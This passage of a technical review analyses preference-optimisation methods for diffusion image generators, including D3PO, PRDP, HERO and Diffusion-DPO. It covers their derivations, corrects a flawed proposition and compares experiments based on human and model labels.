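$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{path}} = -g\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta m_t, \qquad g = \beta\,\sigma\Big(-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\Big).$$

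The steps affect one another only through the number $g$, so two passes over the saved paths are enough. In the first pass, the code runs both networks on every saved latent without keeping activations, adds up the margins and computes $g$. In the second, it works through the steps one at a time, as in a policy gradient, multiplying the gradient of each $m_t$ by $-g$ and adding the results together. It changes the weights only at the end, and the total is the exact gradient of the whole-path loss. (Any dropout has to make the same random choices in both passes.)

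In the example, $g$ is 0.495. The derivatives of the two margins with respect to the factor are 1.667 and −1.728, which add up to −0.061, so the gradient is 0.030. This calculation doesn't require both steps to be in memory at the same time.

The extra computation is one forward pass per step. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, replaying the paths takes about 25% more computation than in D3PO. The first update after sampling doesn't need the extra pass if the reference is a copy of the model that generated the images, because all the margins are zero and $g = \beta/2$.

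The trick had been published before D3PO. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, used it to train text-retrieval models, whose loss compares every example in a batch with all the others. They computed all the representations without gradients, found and stored the derivative of the loss with respect to each one, and then backpropagated through the network a few examples at a time. This gave the same gradient as one large batch and took about 20% longer. A job that had taken eight V100s about a day took 31 hours on a single consumer GPU. Whole-path DPO is an easier case because it has to store only one number per pair.

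*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) gives another reason to avoid whole paths, which is that their probability ratios require integrating over all the intermediate noise. This is a problem when the dataset contains only finished images, but not when the paths were recorded.

In fact, whole-path training has worked at a much larger scale than D3PO's experiments. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, started from the DPO solution for a complete path,

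$$\log\frac{p^*(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} = \frac{r(x_0, c)}{\beta} - \log Z(c),$$

and subtracted two such equations for the same prompt to remove $Z(c)$. They then trained the model so that the difference between two paths' log-ratios matched the difference between their rewards, divided by $\beta$. The loss is the squared error of that match. Unlike D3PO, PRDP needs numerical rewards, but its loss also depends on a path only through the sum of its log-ratios. Without clipping, the two-pass calculation would therefore work for it too.

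Using more than 100,000 prompts, PRDP raised the HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.2685 to 0.3175 on prompts from the training set. DDPO, with the same number of reward queries, lowered it to 0.2464. The two methods were close on 45 simple animal prompts, where PRDP scored 0.3471 and DDPO scored 0.3398. PRDP's whole-path loss was unstable by itself, and the images soon turned into noise. Deng and colleagues fixed this by clipping each step's log-ratio to a small range around its value under the model that had sampled the path.

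### How the step losses relate to the whole-path loss

The function $-\log\sigma(u)$ is convex, so Jensen's inequality says that its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Writing the sum of margins as $T$ times their average gives

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\Big) = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta T\,m_t\Big) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log\sigma(\beta T\,m_t).$$

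The average step loss is therefore an upper bound on the whole-path loss, provided the step losses use $\beta T$ in place of $\beta$. In the example, $T = 2$ and the whole-path loss is 0.683. With $\beta$ doubled, the step losses are 0.874 and 0.524, which average 0.699. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) gives the same inequality, also with $\beta T$, for Diffusion-DPO, which learns from finished images.

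D3PO's loss has no factor of $T$. With 20 steps and $\beta = 0.1$, its average step loss bounds a whole-path loss with $\beta = 0.005$, so the pull towards the reference model is 20 times weaker than in a whole-path loss with $\beta = 0.1$. If training has reached a margin of 5 at every step, the whole-path loss with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply its gradient by 0.00005, and the pair would have almost no further effect on training. D3PO would still multiply the gradient of each step by 0.38, compared with 0.5 at the start.

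The bound is tight only when all the margins are equal. Minimising it encourages the model to favour the preferred path at every step, whereas the whole-path loss lets a bad step on that path lose probability as long as the other steps make up for it.

### The missing constant

The correct solution to the one-step problem subtracts a value that depends on the current latent:

$$p^*(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,e^{(Q^*(x_t, x_{t-1}) - V^*(x_t))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(x_t) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{x_{t-1} \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{Q^*(x_t, x_{t-1})/\beta}\big].$$

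$V^*(x_t)$ measures how good the expected outcome is from $x_t$. For the solution to hold across many steps, $Q^*$ must also subtract the KL penalties of later steps. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) works this out for language models, where each token is a decision, and extends it to denoising in an appendix.

For denoising it takes a simple form. The chosen action is also the next latent, and the only reward comes at the end, so $Q^*(x_t, x_{t-1}) = V^*(x_{t-1})$ and $V^*(x_0) = r(x_0, c)$. Taking logarithms gives

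$$\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)} = V^*(x_{t-1}) - V^*(x_t).$$

The ideal model makes a step more likely in proportion to how much that step improves the prospects of a good final image. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives the same structure for text, where the ratio for each token depends on the difference between two successive values. D3PO's formula leaves out the value of the latent where the step starts. The omission doesn't matter at the first step, because both paths start at the same $x_T$ and its value cancels. At every later step, the paths are at different latents, whose values generally differ.

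Adding up the equation over a whole path cancels all the intermediate values:

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)} = r(x_0, c) - V^*(x_T).$$

Two paths that start from the same noise share $V^*(x_T)$, so the difference between their sums equals the difference between their rewards. For such pairs, the whole-path DPO loss follows from the Bradley–Terry model without approximation.

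PRDP samples its two paths independently, so they start from different noise. Its equation is then exact only if the model can also change the distribution of $x_T$, but $x_T$ always comes from the same Gaussian. The resulting error should be small with the standard noisy sampler, which makes the finished image almost independent of the starting noise. D3PO avoids the error completely by starting both paths from the same noise.

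The example pair is simple enough to solve by hand. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward of $-x_0^2$, these are the log-ratios that the ideal model would assign:

| Step | Preferred path | Other path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.144 | 0.213 | −0.357 |
| Last | 0.471 | −0.636 | 1.107 |
| Whole path | 0.328 | −0.422 | 0.750 |

The rewards are −0.25 and −1, so the whole-path difference is exactly right. But the ideal model makes the preferred path's first step less likely than the reference model does, while D3PO trains the model to make it more likely. At the last step, D3PO's formula would give a difference of 0.75, the gap in rewards, instead of 1.107, because it ignores the preferred path's worse starting point for that step.

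Papers on language models handle the constant in other ways. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes it out separately for each partial answer and notes that it is hard to estimate. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) changes the objective so that the constant is the same in every state, then normalises by length so that the constant cancels between conversations with different numbers of turns. Denoising paths from one sampler all have the same length, so they wouldn't need the length normalisation.

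### Checking Proposition 2

Proposition 2 concerns the other gap in D3PO's derivation, the replacement of a path's total reward with the action value of its first step. It assumes that the total reward $X_i$ of path $i$ follows a normal distribution around the action value $Q_i$, with variance $\nu^2$. It compares the choice probability $p = \sigma(X_1 - X_0)$ with the approximation $\tilde p = \sigma(Q_1 - Q_0)$ and concludes that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

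$$|p - \tilde p| < \frac{(\xi^2 + 1)(e^{\nu^2} - 1)}{16\,\xi\,\delta},$$

where $\xi$ is the largest ratio allowed between $e^{Q_1}$ and $e^{Q_0}$.

The proof begins by replacing the expectation of a ratio with a ratio of expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{X_1}}{e^{X_1} + e^{X_0}}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{X_1}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{X_1} + e^{X_0}]}.$$

This is false in general. With $Q_1 - Q_0 = 2$ and $\nu = 1$, the left side is 0.816 and the right side is 0.881. The proof uses the same step for the expectation of $p^2$, which leads to a contradiction. The two paths' probabilities of winning add up to 1, so they must have the same variance, but the proof's formulas for the two variances differ by a factor of $e^{2(Q_1 - Q_0)}$, which is about 55 here.

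The proof then applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of a deviation of at least $t$ to the variance divided by $t^2$, but it divides by $t$ instead of $t^2$. A correct application would put the square root of the right-hand side in the final bound, which is much larger when that side is small. With $\xi = e^2$, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the published bound is 0.095, and its square root is 0.31.

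The proposition itself is false, not just its proof. For two paths with equal action values, with the same $\xi$ and $\delta$ and with $\nu = 0.01$, the proposition implies that the error stays below 0.00094 at least 95% of the time, but it actually does so only about 21% of the time.

A valid bound is easy to find. The logistic function never has a slope above 1/4, so the error in the probability is at most a quarter of the error in the reward difference. If the two rewards are independent, Chebyshev's inequality then gives

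$$|p - \tilde p| \le \frac{\nu}{4}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this is 0.16, but with $\nu = 1$ it exceeds 1 and says nothing. For the approximation to be good, the first denoising step would have to settle almost the entire reward. That seems unlikely when the sampler adds fresh noise at every later step. The whole-path derivation makes the question moot, because it never replaces the total reward.

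### Why the rule can still work

At the start of training, every margin is zero and every logistic weight is 1/2. Adding up the gradients of D3PO's step losses then gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta L_t = -\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}^w \mid x_t^w, c) - \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}^l \mid x_t^l, c)\Big).$$

This is exactly the gradient of the whole-path DPO loss, and also a REINFORCE update with a reward of +1 for the preferred path and −1 for the other. Averaged over many pairs, it points in the direction that makes people prefer the new model's images to the old model's more often.

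The missing values $V^*(x_t)$ drop out of that average for the same reason that a baseline does in a policy gradient. Crediting a step for starting from a promising latent adds noise but no bias. A poor step also sometimes ends up on the preferred path, as in the example, but over many pairs this happens less often than it does for a good step from the same latent.

The two updates can disagree as training changes the model. In the example, while the factor is still 0.8, the two step gradients add up to an update that lowers it, as the whole-path loss does. At 0.7, the first step's margin is negative, so D3PO gives that step more weight, and the combined update raises the factor while the whole-path update still lowers it. A small $\beta$ delays this by keeping the weights close to 1/2. Fresh images also help, because the averaging argument holds only for samples from the current model. In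 a comparison on 45 prompts, Deng and colleagues found that PRDP with fresh images took about 10 of its 100 rounds to match a version trained on a fixed set, then kept improving.

D3PO is best understood as a policy gradient on wins and losses. In practice, this means generating pairs of images from the current model, raising the probability of every denoising step that led to the preferred image, lowering the probability of every step that led to the other, and replacing the images before the model has changed much. To get the loss that DPO's derivation actually supports, one can use the two-pass calculation on pairs with shared noise.

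Published criticism has focused on the assumption that preferences stay constant across denoising steps, which Liu and colleagues call a key limitation of the early DPO methods for diffusion models. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize D3PO in detail in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*. They argue that the quality of a noisy latent is the average reward of all the images it could lead to, which can't be determined from one finished image. They also estimated the rewards of intermediate latents and found pairs that ranked in the opposite order from their finished images. This is a fair objection to D3PO's assumption, though the averaging argument suggests that the wrong labels mostly slow early training.

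Their other objection concerns the direction of the gradient. If the network responds in a similar way to both latents, the D3PO update moves the mean in the direction

$$(x_{t-1}^w - x_{t-1}^l) + \big(\mu_\theta(x_t^l) - \mu_\theta(x_t^w)\big).$$

Ren and colleagues note that the second bracket points towards the rejected path. Their conclusion that the bracket weakens training looks less convincing. Each latent is its mean plus the noise that the sampler added, so for the model that sampled the paths, the whole expression equals $\sigma_t(z^w - z^l)$, the difference between the noise added on the two paths. The second bracket only removes the distance that already separated the paths before this step, which a policy gradient should ignore.

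TailorPO fixes this by sampling two candidates for $x_{t-1}$ from the same $x_t$. It ranks them by estimated reward, applies the DPO loss to that one step and continues from the better candidate. Both candidates share $V^*(x_t)$, so the missing constant cancels at every step, whereas in D3PO it cancels only at the first. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TailorPO reached higher reward scores than the earlier methods it was compared with. But a person can't rank two noisy latents, so TailorPO needs a reward model, which D3PO was designed to avoid.

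## What experiments with human labels found

In some of Yang and colleagues' tests of D3PO, a computer picked the better image of each pair by a fixed rule, and in others people judged the images.

### Choices made by a computer

The rule favoured the image with the smaller file, the larger file or the higher score from the LAION aesthetic predictor, depending on the run. The prompts named 45 common animals. Each run lasted 400 epochs with 80 new images per epoch, or 32,000 images in total. Yang and colleagues used five random seeds.

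D3PO was trained only on which image won each comparison, while DDPO, DPOK and reward-weighted training used the actual scores. D3PO still came close to them on all three goals. This makes sense if D3PO is in effect a policy gradient on wins and losses. The raw size of a score matters little in DDPO too, because DDPO rescales each reward by the typical spread of rewards for its prompt.

Human labels are much less consistent than rewards computed from file size. In *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on generators that need only a few denoising steps, 15 people rated the same 320 images from four models. The rank correlation between pairs of raters averaged only 0.35 for match to the prompt and 0.32 for aesthetics. All 15 still gave the same model the highest average, so noisy labels can show clearly which model people prefer, but only with many of them.

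### Hands, anime figures and unsafe images

In three of the experiments with people, the model generated seven images from the same starting noise, and a labeller tagged the deformed or unsafe ones instead of comparing pairs. Every untagged image counted as better than every tagged one, with no ranking inside either group. Tagging three of the seven images therefore gives 12 preference pairs.

The hand experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a single prompt, "1 hand". People labeled 5,000 images, 1,000 in each of five epochs. Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, give D3PO's final rate of normal hands as 33.3%, and they measured 11.9% for the untuned model. D3PO helped a lot, but two thirds of the hands were still wrong. Many early labels were probably wasted, because a group of seven images with no normal hand yields no pairs. At a rate of 11.9%, about 40% of groups would contain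 no normal hand if the images were independent.

For anime figures, Yang and colleagues switched to Anything v5, a model known for such characters. They took 442 illustrations from games and used tagging software to turn each into a prompt. An image counted as deformed if, for example, the character had three legs. The deformity rate fell sharply at first and then levelled off, but they don't say how many labels this took.

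The safety experiment used 14 suggestive prompts, such as "provocative art", and 1,000 images per epoch for ten epochs. One person tagged the unsafe images and another checked the tags. By the end the model consistently produced safe images, but it was tested on the same prompts it had trained on. Yang and colleagues report only the safety rate, so the test doesn't show how well the images still matched their prompts.

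### Matching images to prompts

The largest and most informative experiment ran for ten epochs. In each epoch, the model made two images for each of 4,000 prompts, and 16 human evaluators chose the one that matched the prompt better. They made 40,000 comparisons in total, or 2,500 each if they shared the work equally. The prompts covered people, art, animals and outdoor scenes.

Five other people then judged the results on 300 prompts. The comparison included the original model, a model fine-tuned only on the preferred images, and one trained with reward weighting. CLIP and BLIP in the table are networks that score how well an image matches a text.

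| Training | Human preference | CLIP | BLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 30.7 | 1.95 | 0.04 |
| Preferred images only | 11% | 31.0 | 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Reward weighting | 18.7% | 31.5 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| D3PO | 55.7% | 31.9 | 2.06 | 0.27 |

The percentages match 44, 33, 56 and 167 prompts out of 300, so they are probably the share of prompts each model won. If so, D3PO's lead is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain both reward weighting's lead over the original model and the apparent harm from training only on preferred images. Among the prompts that either D3PO or the original model won, D3PO won 79%. D3PO also did best on all three automatic scores without training on any of them, so it is unlikely to have just exploited a flaw in one.

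The table has no row for DDPO or DPOK, the closest rivals in the computer tests. The most useful comparison would be with DDPO run against a reward model trained on the same 40,000 choices. Without that, the experiment shows that training directly on human choices works, but not that skipping the reward model saves labels or gives better images. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training ImageReward took 137,000 human comparisons. That is more than three times as many, but other researchers can reuse the finished reward model.

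It is also unclear how far the result carries over to newer generators. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is small and old, and it makes obvious mistakes that people can agree on. A stronger model makes fewer of them, so each comparison may improve it less.

### What the labels cost

At ten seconds per comparison, 40,000 comparisons take 111 hours, or about seven hours for each of D3PO's 16 evaluators. Careful labelling takes longer, and the 22 annotators for *ImagenWorld* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, spent 30 to 90 seconds on each annotation. Its developers capped the work at 200 samples per person per week to limit fatigue. At that pace, D3PO's evaluators would have needed about 12 weeks. The ImagenWorld annotators had to point out specific faults, which is harder than choosing between two images, so the figure for D3PO lies between these two estimates.

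Labellers also have to wait while the model trains between rounds. Hiranaka and colleagues found that training on only the last few of the 20 denoising steps still worked reasonably well and cut training time per round from about ten minutes to two and a half.

### HERO: learning from about a thousand labels

Hiranaka and colleagues designed HERO to need far fewer labels than D3PO. In each round, one person sorts the new images into good and bad, and picks the best of the good ones. A small network then learns to turn each finished latent into a vector $e$, so that good images end up close to the best one and bad images end up far from it. For one good and one bad image, its loss is

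$$L = \max\big(0,\ S(e_{\text{best}}, e_{\text{bad}}) - S(e_{\text{best}}, e_{\text{good}}) + 0.5\big),$$

where $S$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. (The published formula has the two similarities the other way round, which would push good images away from the best one. This is presumably a misprint.) Each image's reward is its similarity to the best image, and DDPO trains the generator on those rewards. Hiranaka and colleagues say this avoids training a reward model. It seems fairer to call the network a small, temporary reward model that learns from the latest labels.

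HERO also reuses starting noise. After the first round, half of the new images start from noise close to that of the best image, and the rest start from noise close to that of the good images. This raises the share of good images in each batch, so the person spends less time looking at bad ones.

On the hand task, HERO reached 34.2% normal hands with 1,152 labels, while D3PO reached 33.3% with 5,000. The resulting claim that HERO is four times as label-efficient is somewhat uncertain.

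The D3PO figure comes from the original paper, where different people decided what counts as a normal hand. HERO's final images also start from the saved noise, while D3PO's start from fresh noise, so part of HERO's gain may come from the starting noise rather than the model's weights.

Four other tasks used 512 labels each. The table gives the share of images that met the task's conditions:

| Task | Original model | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | DreamBooth | DDPO with PickScore | HERO |
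|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Black cat in a cardboard box | 42.2% | 36.5% | 45.3% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 40.6% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41.2% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 37.5% | 99.5% |

DreamBooth fine-tunes a model on a few example images, here four that the evaluators had picked. PickScore is a reward model trained on 584,000 preference pairs. HERO did best on every task, but on the train window task a better prompt did nearly as well without training.

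The PickScore results are the best argument here for asking people directly. DDPO trained against PickScore for 50 epochs, compared with HERO's eight, but scored below the original model on the train window prompt. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people generally prefer a landscape without a window in the way. If so, a reward model of general taste would penalise the window that this prompt requests.

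Much of HERO's success comes from the labels and the reused noise rather than the learned similarity. On the narcissus task, replacing the similarity reward with 1 for good and 0 for bad still gave a 78% success rate. The evidence is also limited to three people, who each labelled images for one training run per task and then judged all the methods for that run. This is a sensible way to test whether a model has learned what someone wants, but the judges could have been biased towards the model they had trained.

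HERO offers better evidence than D3PO that safety training carries over to new prompts. After the model was trained on the single prompt "sexy", 87.0% of its images for D3PO's 14 prompts were safe, up from 57.5%.

### Studies where a model stands in for people

Many later papers on human preferences collect few or no new labels during training. Ren and colleagues trained TailorPO entirely on reward models' judgements and brought in ten users only to compare the final images. *Diffusion-APO* (2026), which fine-tunes video generators, labels each new pair with a ranking model trained on human annotations. A variant that takes less compute pairs a new video with one people have already labelled. If they had preferred the stored video, the new one automatically counts as worse. This rule becomes less reliable as the generator improves, because its new videos may be better than the stored ones.

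He and colleagues let the generator label its own images. They began with 50,000 existing human-labelled pairs, about 6% of the usual dataset. The model then ranked its new images by how much lower its denoising error on each was than the original model's. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gave an ImageReward score of 0.23, compared with 0.21 for Diffusion-DPO on the full dataset, but a slightly lower PickScore (21.00 against 21.07). The model's labels add no new human judgements, so they can only extend the preferences learned from the first 50,000 pairs to new images.

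*Z-Image* (2025), which presents an image generator, describes manual collection of preference pairs as a bottleneck. The generator's developers therefore used a vision-language model to produce the pairs and had people check them.

Collecting new human labels still makes sense where no suitable reward model exists. For *The urban right to AI* (2026), a thesis on public space, people used a slider to compare pairs of images of urban spaces on several criteria. The training code reduced each slider position to a win or loss and settled conflicts between criteria by majority, so it lost information about how strong people's preferences were and where the criteria conflicted. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL on the resulting labels with DPO took only a single A100 GPU.

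### Tuning to one person's taste

If people disagree as much as the FestDPO raters did, a model trained on everyone's choices will suit some of them poorly. In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one model to serve many users. A vision-language model converts four of a user's past choices into a vector, which enters the generator through extra attention layers. Training uses a DPO loss on stored choices from Pick-a-Pic, a large public dataset. The model can adapt to a new user from only four comparisons, without further training.

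Dang and colleagues report that this model beat the untuned one in 83% of comparisons for users seen in training and 78% for new users. The preprint's abstract gives an average of 76%. The judge was GPT-4o, which was given four of the user's choices and agreed with real users 83% of the time. A larger problem is that preference tuning usually improves images for everyone, so beating an untuned model doesn't show that personalization helped. *PIPE*, which describes each user as a mixture of a few basic types, reports a 63.2% win rate over Dang and colleagues' method.

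Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, ran the missing control with real people. They collected about 70,000 new ratings from some 200 people, with 15 ratings per image, and trained a model to predict each person's scores. They used it to search for better prompts and left the generator's weights alone. Participants then made 7,650 comparisons, and the results on an Elo scale were:

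| Image | Score |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the participant | 1065 |
| Optimised for someone else | 1038 |
| Not optimised | 1016 |
| Optimised for HPSv3, a general reward model | 959 |

Personalisation has a real but small effect. By the usual Elo formula, people would choose an image made for them over one made for someone else about 54% of the time. Part of the difficulty is predicting what each person will prefer. On pairs where people disagreed, the predictor was right 61% of the time for users it had trained on and 55% for new users, compared with 50% for guessing.

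Bai and Hu (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, also leave the generator frozen. They describe each user by 50 weights on visual attributes and correctly predict about 77% of held-out choices. This isn't directly comparable with the 66% that Maerten and colleagues report for new users, because raters in the Maerten study scored many images almost equally. Leaving out those near-ties raised the 66% to nearly 80%.

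Changing the weights for each person is rarer. *PAPA* (Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a diffusion model directly on a user's feedback as it arrives, without a reward model. Its code covers handwritten digits and fashion images, which are much simpler than the output of a text-to-image model. In a small example from HERO using Stable Diffusion, two evaluators trained separate models on the train-window prompt, one favouring green mountains and the other snowy ones. Each preference carried over to a new prompt about a hiker on a hill.

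## Training on finished images with fresh noise added

Preference training, like pre-training, can use finished images with random noise added. It doesn't need a record of the denoising steps that produced each image, so the images can come from any source, including other generators.

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known method of this kind. *SEE-DPO* (2024) describes it as a way around the memory limits of applying DPO directly to diffusion models. D3PO assumes that every step on the preferred path was better, whereas Diffusion-DPO replaces the unknown path with random noising. One update works as follows:

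1. Take a stored preference pair and draw a random noise level $t$.
2. Add noise to both finished images to bring them to that level.
3. Run the trainable network and the frozen reference network on both noisy images, and measure how well each predicts the added noise. This gives four squared errors.
4. Combine the four errors into one loss and run one backward pass.

### From whole paths to four squared errors

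The derivation in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) starts by giving a reward $R(c, x_{0:T})$ to the whole denoising path. The reward of a finished image is then the average of $R$ over the paths that could have led to it. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x_{0:T} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[R(c, x_{0:T})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)\big).$$

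This objective already differs from the usual one because its penalty compares whole denoising paths instead of finished images. As in DPOK, the path penalty is an upper bound on the usual penalty.

The rest of DPO's argument carries over. The reward of a path equals $\beta$ times its log-ratio, plus a constant that cancels between two images for the same prompt. (As in PRDP, this ignores a small error that comes from the fixed distribution of the starting noise.) Write $\Lambda$ for the log-ratio of a path:

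$$\Lambda(x_{0:T}) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model then gives the loss for one pair:

$$L_1 = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}^w \mid x_0^w, c)}\big[\Lambda(x_{0:T}^w)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}^l \mid x_0^l, c)}\big[\Lambda(x_{0:T}^l)\big]\Big).$$

Nobody can compute this, because the averages run over the paths that the model would have taken to one particular image. The sampler can't aim at a chosen image. Diffusion-DPO therefore draws the paths from the noising process $q(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)$ instead. This is the boldest approximation in the derivation, and its effect is easy to write down. For either image,

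$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0, c)}[\Lambda] = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T} \mid x_0, c)\big),$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)}[\Lambda] = \text{ELBO}_\theta(x_0, c) - \text{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(x_0, c).$$

Both are zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical. After that, either can be larger than the other, so the replacement is not a bound.

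The difference between two ELBOs is a difference between denoising errors. Let $e_\theta = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$ be the error of the fine-tuned network on a noisy image and $e_{\text{ref}}$ the error of the reference network on the same one. For Gaussian steps with fixed variances, this conversion is exact:

$$\text{ELBO}_\theta - \text{ELBO}_{\text{ref}} = -T\,\mathbb{E}_{t, \epsilon}\big[w_t\,(e_\theta - e_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

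The average over noise levels is still inside the logistic function, so an unbiased estimate of the loss would need every noise level. Jensen's inequality moves the average outside, as it did for the step losses of recorded paths, and gives an upper bound that can be estimated from a single random $t$. Later papers derive the same loss in different orders. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* substitutes the noising process first and then applies Jensen's inequality, while *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) does the reverse. This loss is an upper bound on the version that uses noised paths, but not on the original $L_1$.

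The last approximation treats the weight $w_t$ as a constant. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and step variances of $1-\alpha_t$, the true weight falls from 0.5 at the lowest noise level to about 0.005 in the middle of the range. Dropping it therefore gives the noisier levels far more influence than the derivation would. The final loss is

$$L_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-B\big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\text{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\text{ref}}^l)\big]\Big),$$

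where $B$ combines $\beta$, $T$ and the constant weight. Experiments usually report values of 3,000 to 5,000 for $\beta$, which look enormous beside D3PO's 0.1, presumably because they already include the factor $T$.

### How the loss can fall while both images get worse

Suppose the reference network has an error of 0.100 on the preferred image and 0.120 on the other, averaged over the numbers in the latent, and take $B = 500$. The table compares two possible results of training:

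| Network | Error on preferred image | Error on other image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.693 |
| Result A | 0.099 | 0.121 | 0.313 |
| Result B | 0.102 | 0.126 | 0.127 |

In result A, the network denoises the preferred image slightly better and the other slightly worse, as intended. In result B, it denoises both images worse, with the error rising by 0.002 on the preferred image and by 0.006 on the other. The bracket is then −0.004, the input to the logistic function is 2, and the loss is 0.127, which makes B the better model by this measure.

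The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so lowering the preferred image's error by 0.001 reduces the loss exactly as much as raising the other image's error by 0.001. Raising the error is much easier, because a pre-trained network already predicts noise about as well as it can. Its error on the preferred image can fall only a little, but its error on the other image can rise without limit.

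The logistic function slows this down, because a pair has less influence on training as its gap widens. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* ends its derivation with a simplified loss that omits the logistic function, and minimising this loss would increase the error on rejected images without limit. Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* that even with the logistic function, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the network has no finite target.

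In a toy experiment, *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters in a plane, labelled half the clusters good and half bad, and applied Diffusion-DPO. The model's output deviated from the ideal distribution, and after long training it collapsed onto only part of the good data.

### What training on stored pairs achieves

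The standard dataset is Pick-a-Pic v2, with about 900,000 pairs of images for 58,000 prompts. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, used it to compare several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most runs used 1,000 updates of 2,048 pairs each. Five scoring networks then judged whether the fine-tuned model's image beat the original model's for the same prompt and random seed. These are the average win rates on the dataset's test prompts:

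| Training | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 69.4% |
| Diffusion-KTO, described below | 74.2% |
| Ordinary training on preferred images only | 76.8% |
| Diffusion-DPO with Kang and colleagues' changes | 78.8% |

Ordinary training on the preferred images beat Diffusion-DPO, even though it ignores the rejected ones. In D3PO's experiment with human labels, the same approach showed no clear benefit, but there the model was trained on its own images. According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, the images in the preference datasets are generally better than anything Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes. A weak model can therefore improve just by imitating them, and some of the improvement that papers on this model attribute to preference learning may come from imitation.

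Another measurement by Kang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took 5,000 held-out image pairs and checked how often a fine-tuned model's denoising error, relative to the reference model's, had improved more on the preferred image than on the other. For the published Diffusion-DPO model, the rate was 48.3%, no better than guessing. The model makes better images, but it hasn't learned to tell which image in a pair is better, at least by the measure its own loss uses.

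Kang and colleagues changed the method in two ways. They replaced the frozen reference with a copy of the current model every 32 to 128 updates, but stopped once the reference had moved a set distance from the original. Without that limit, the model could no longer make plausible images. They also drew high noise levels more often and gave them more weight, because differences in denoising error are smaller there. Updating the reference accounted for most of the gain and reached a win rate of 76.8% by itself. Drawing high noise levels more often, without the other changes, lowered the win rate to 67.8%.

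The moving reference loosens the penalty, but that doesn't explain the whole effect. Cutting $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000 with a fixed reference barely helped, and raising the learning rate fivefold severely degraded the model. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the full method raised the win rate from 65.1% to 69.3%.

A 2026 revision moves the problem from training to sampling. Preference-guided diffusion (PGD) keeps the original network and adds an exaggerated share of what fine-tuning changed, in the same way that classifier-free guidance exaggerates the effect of a prompt:

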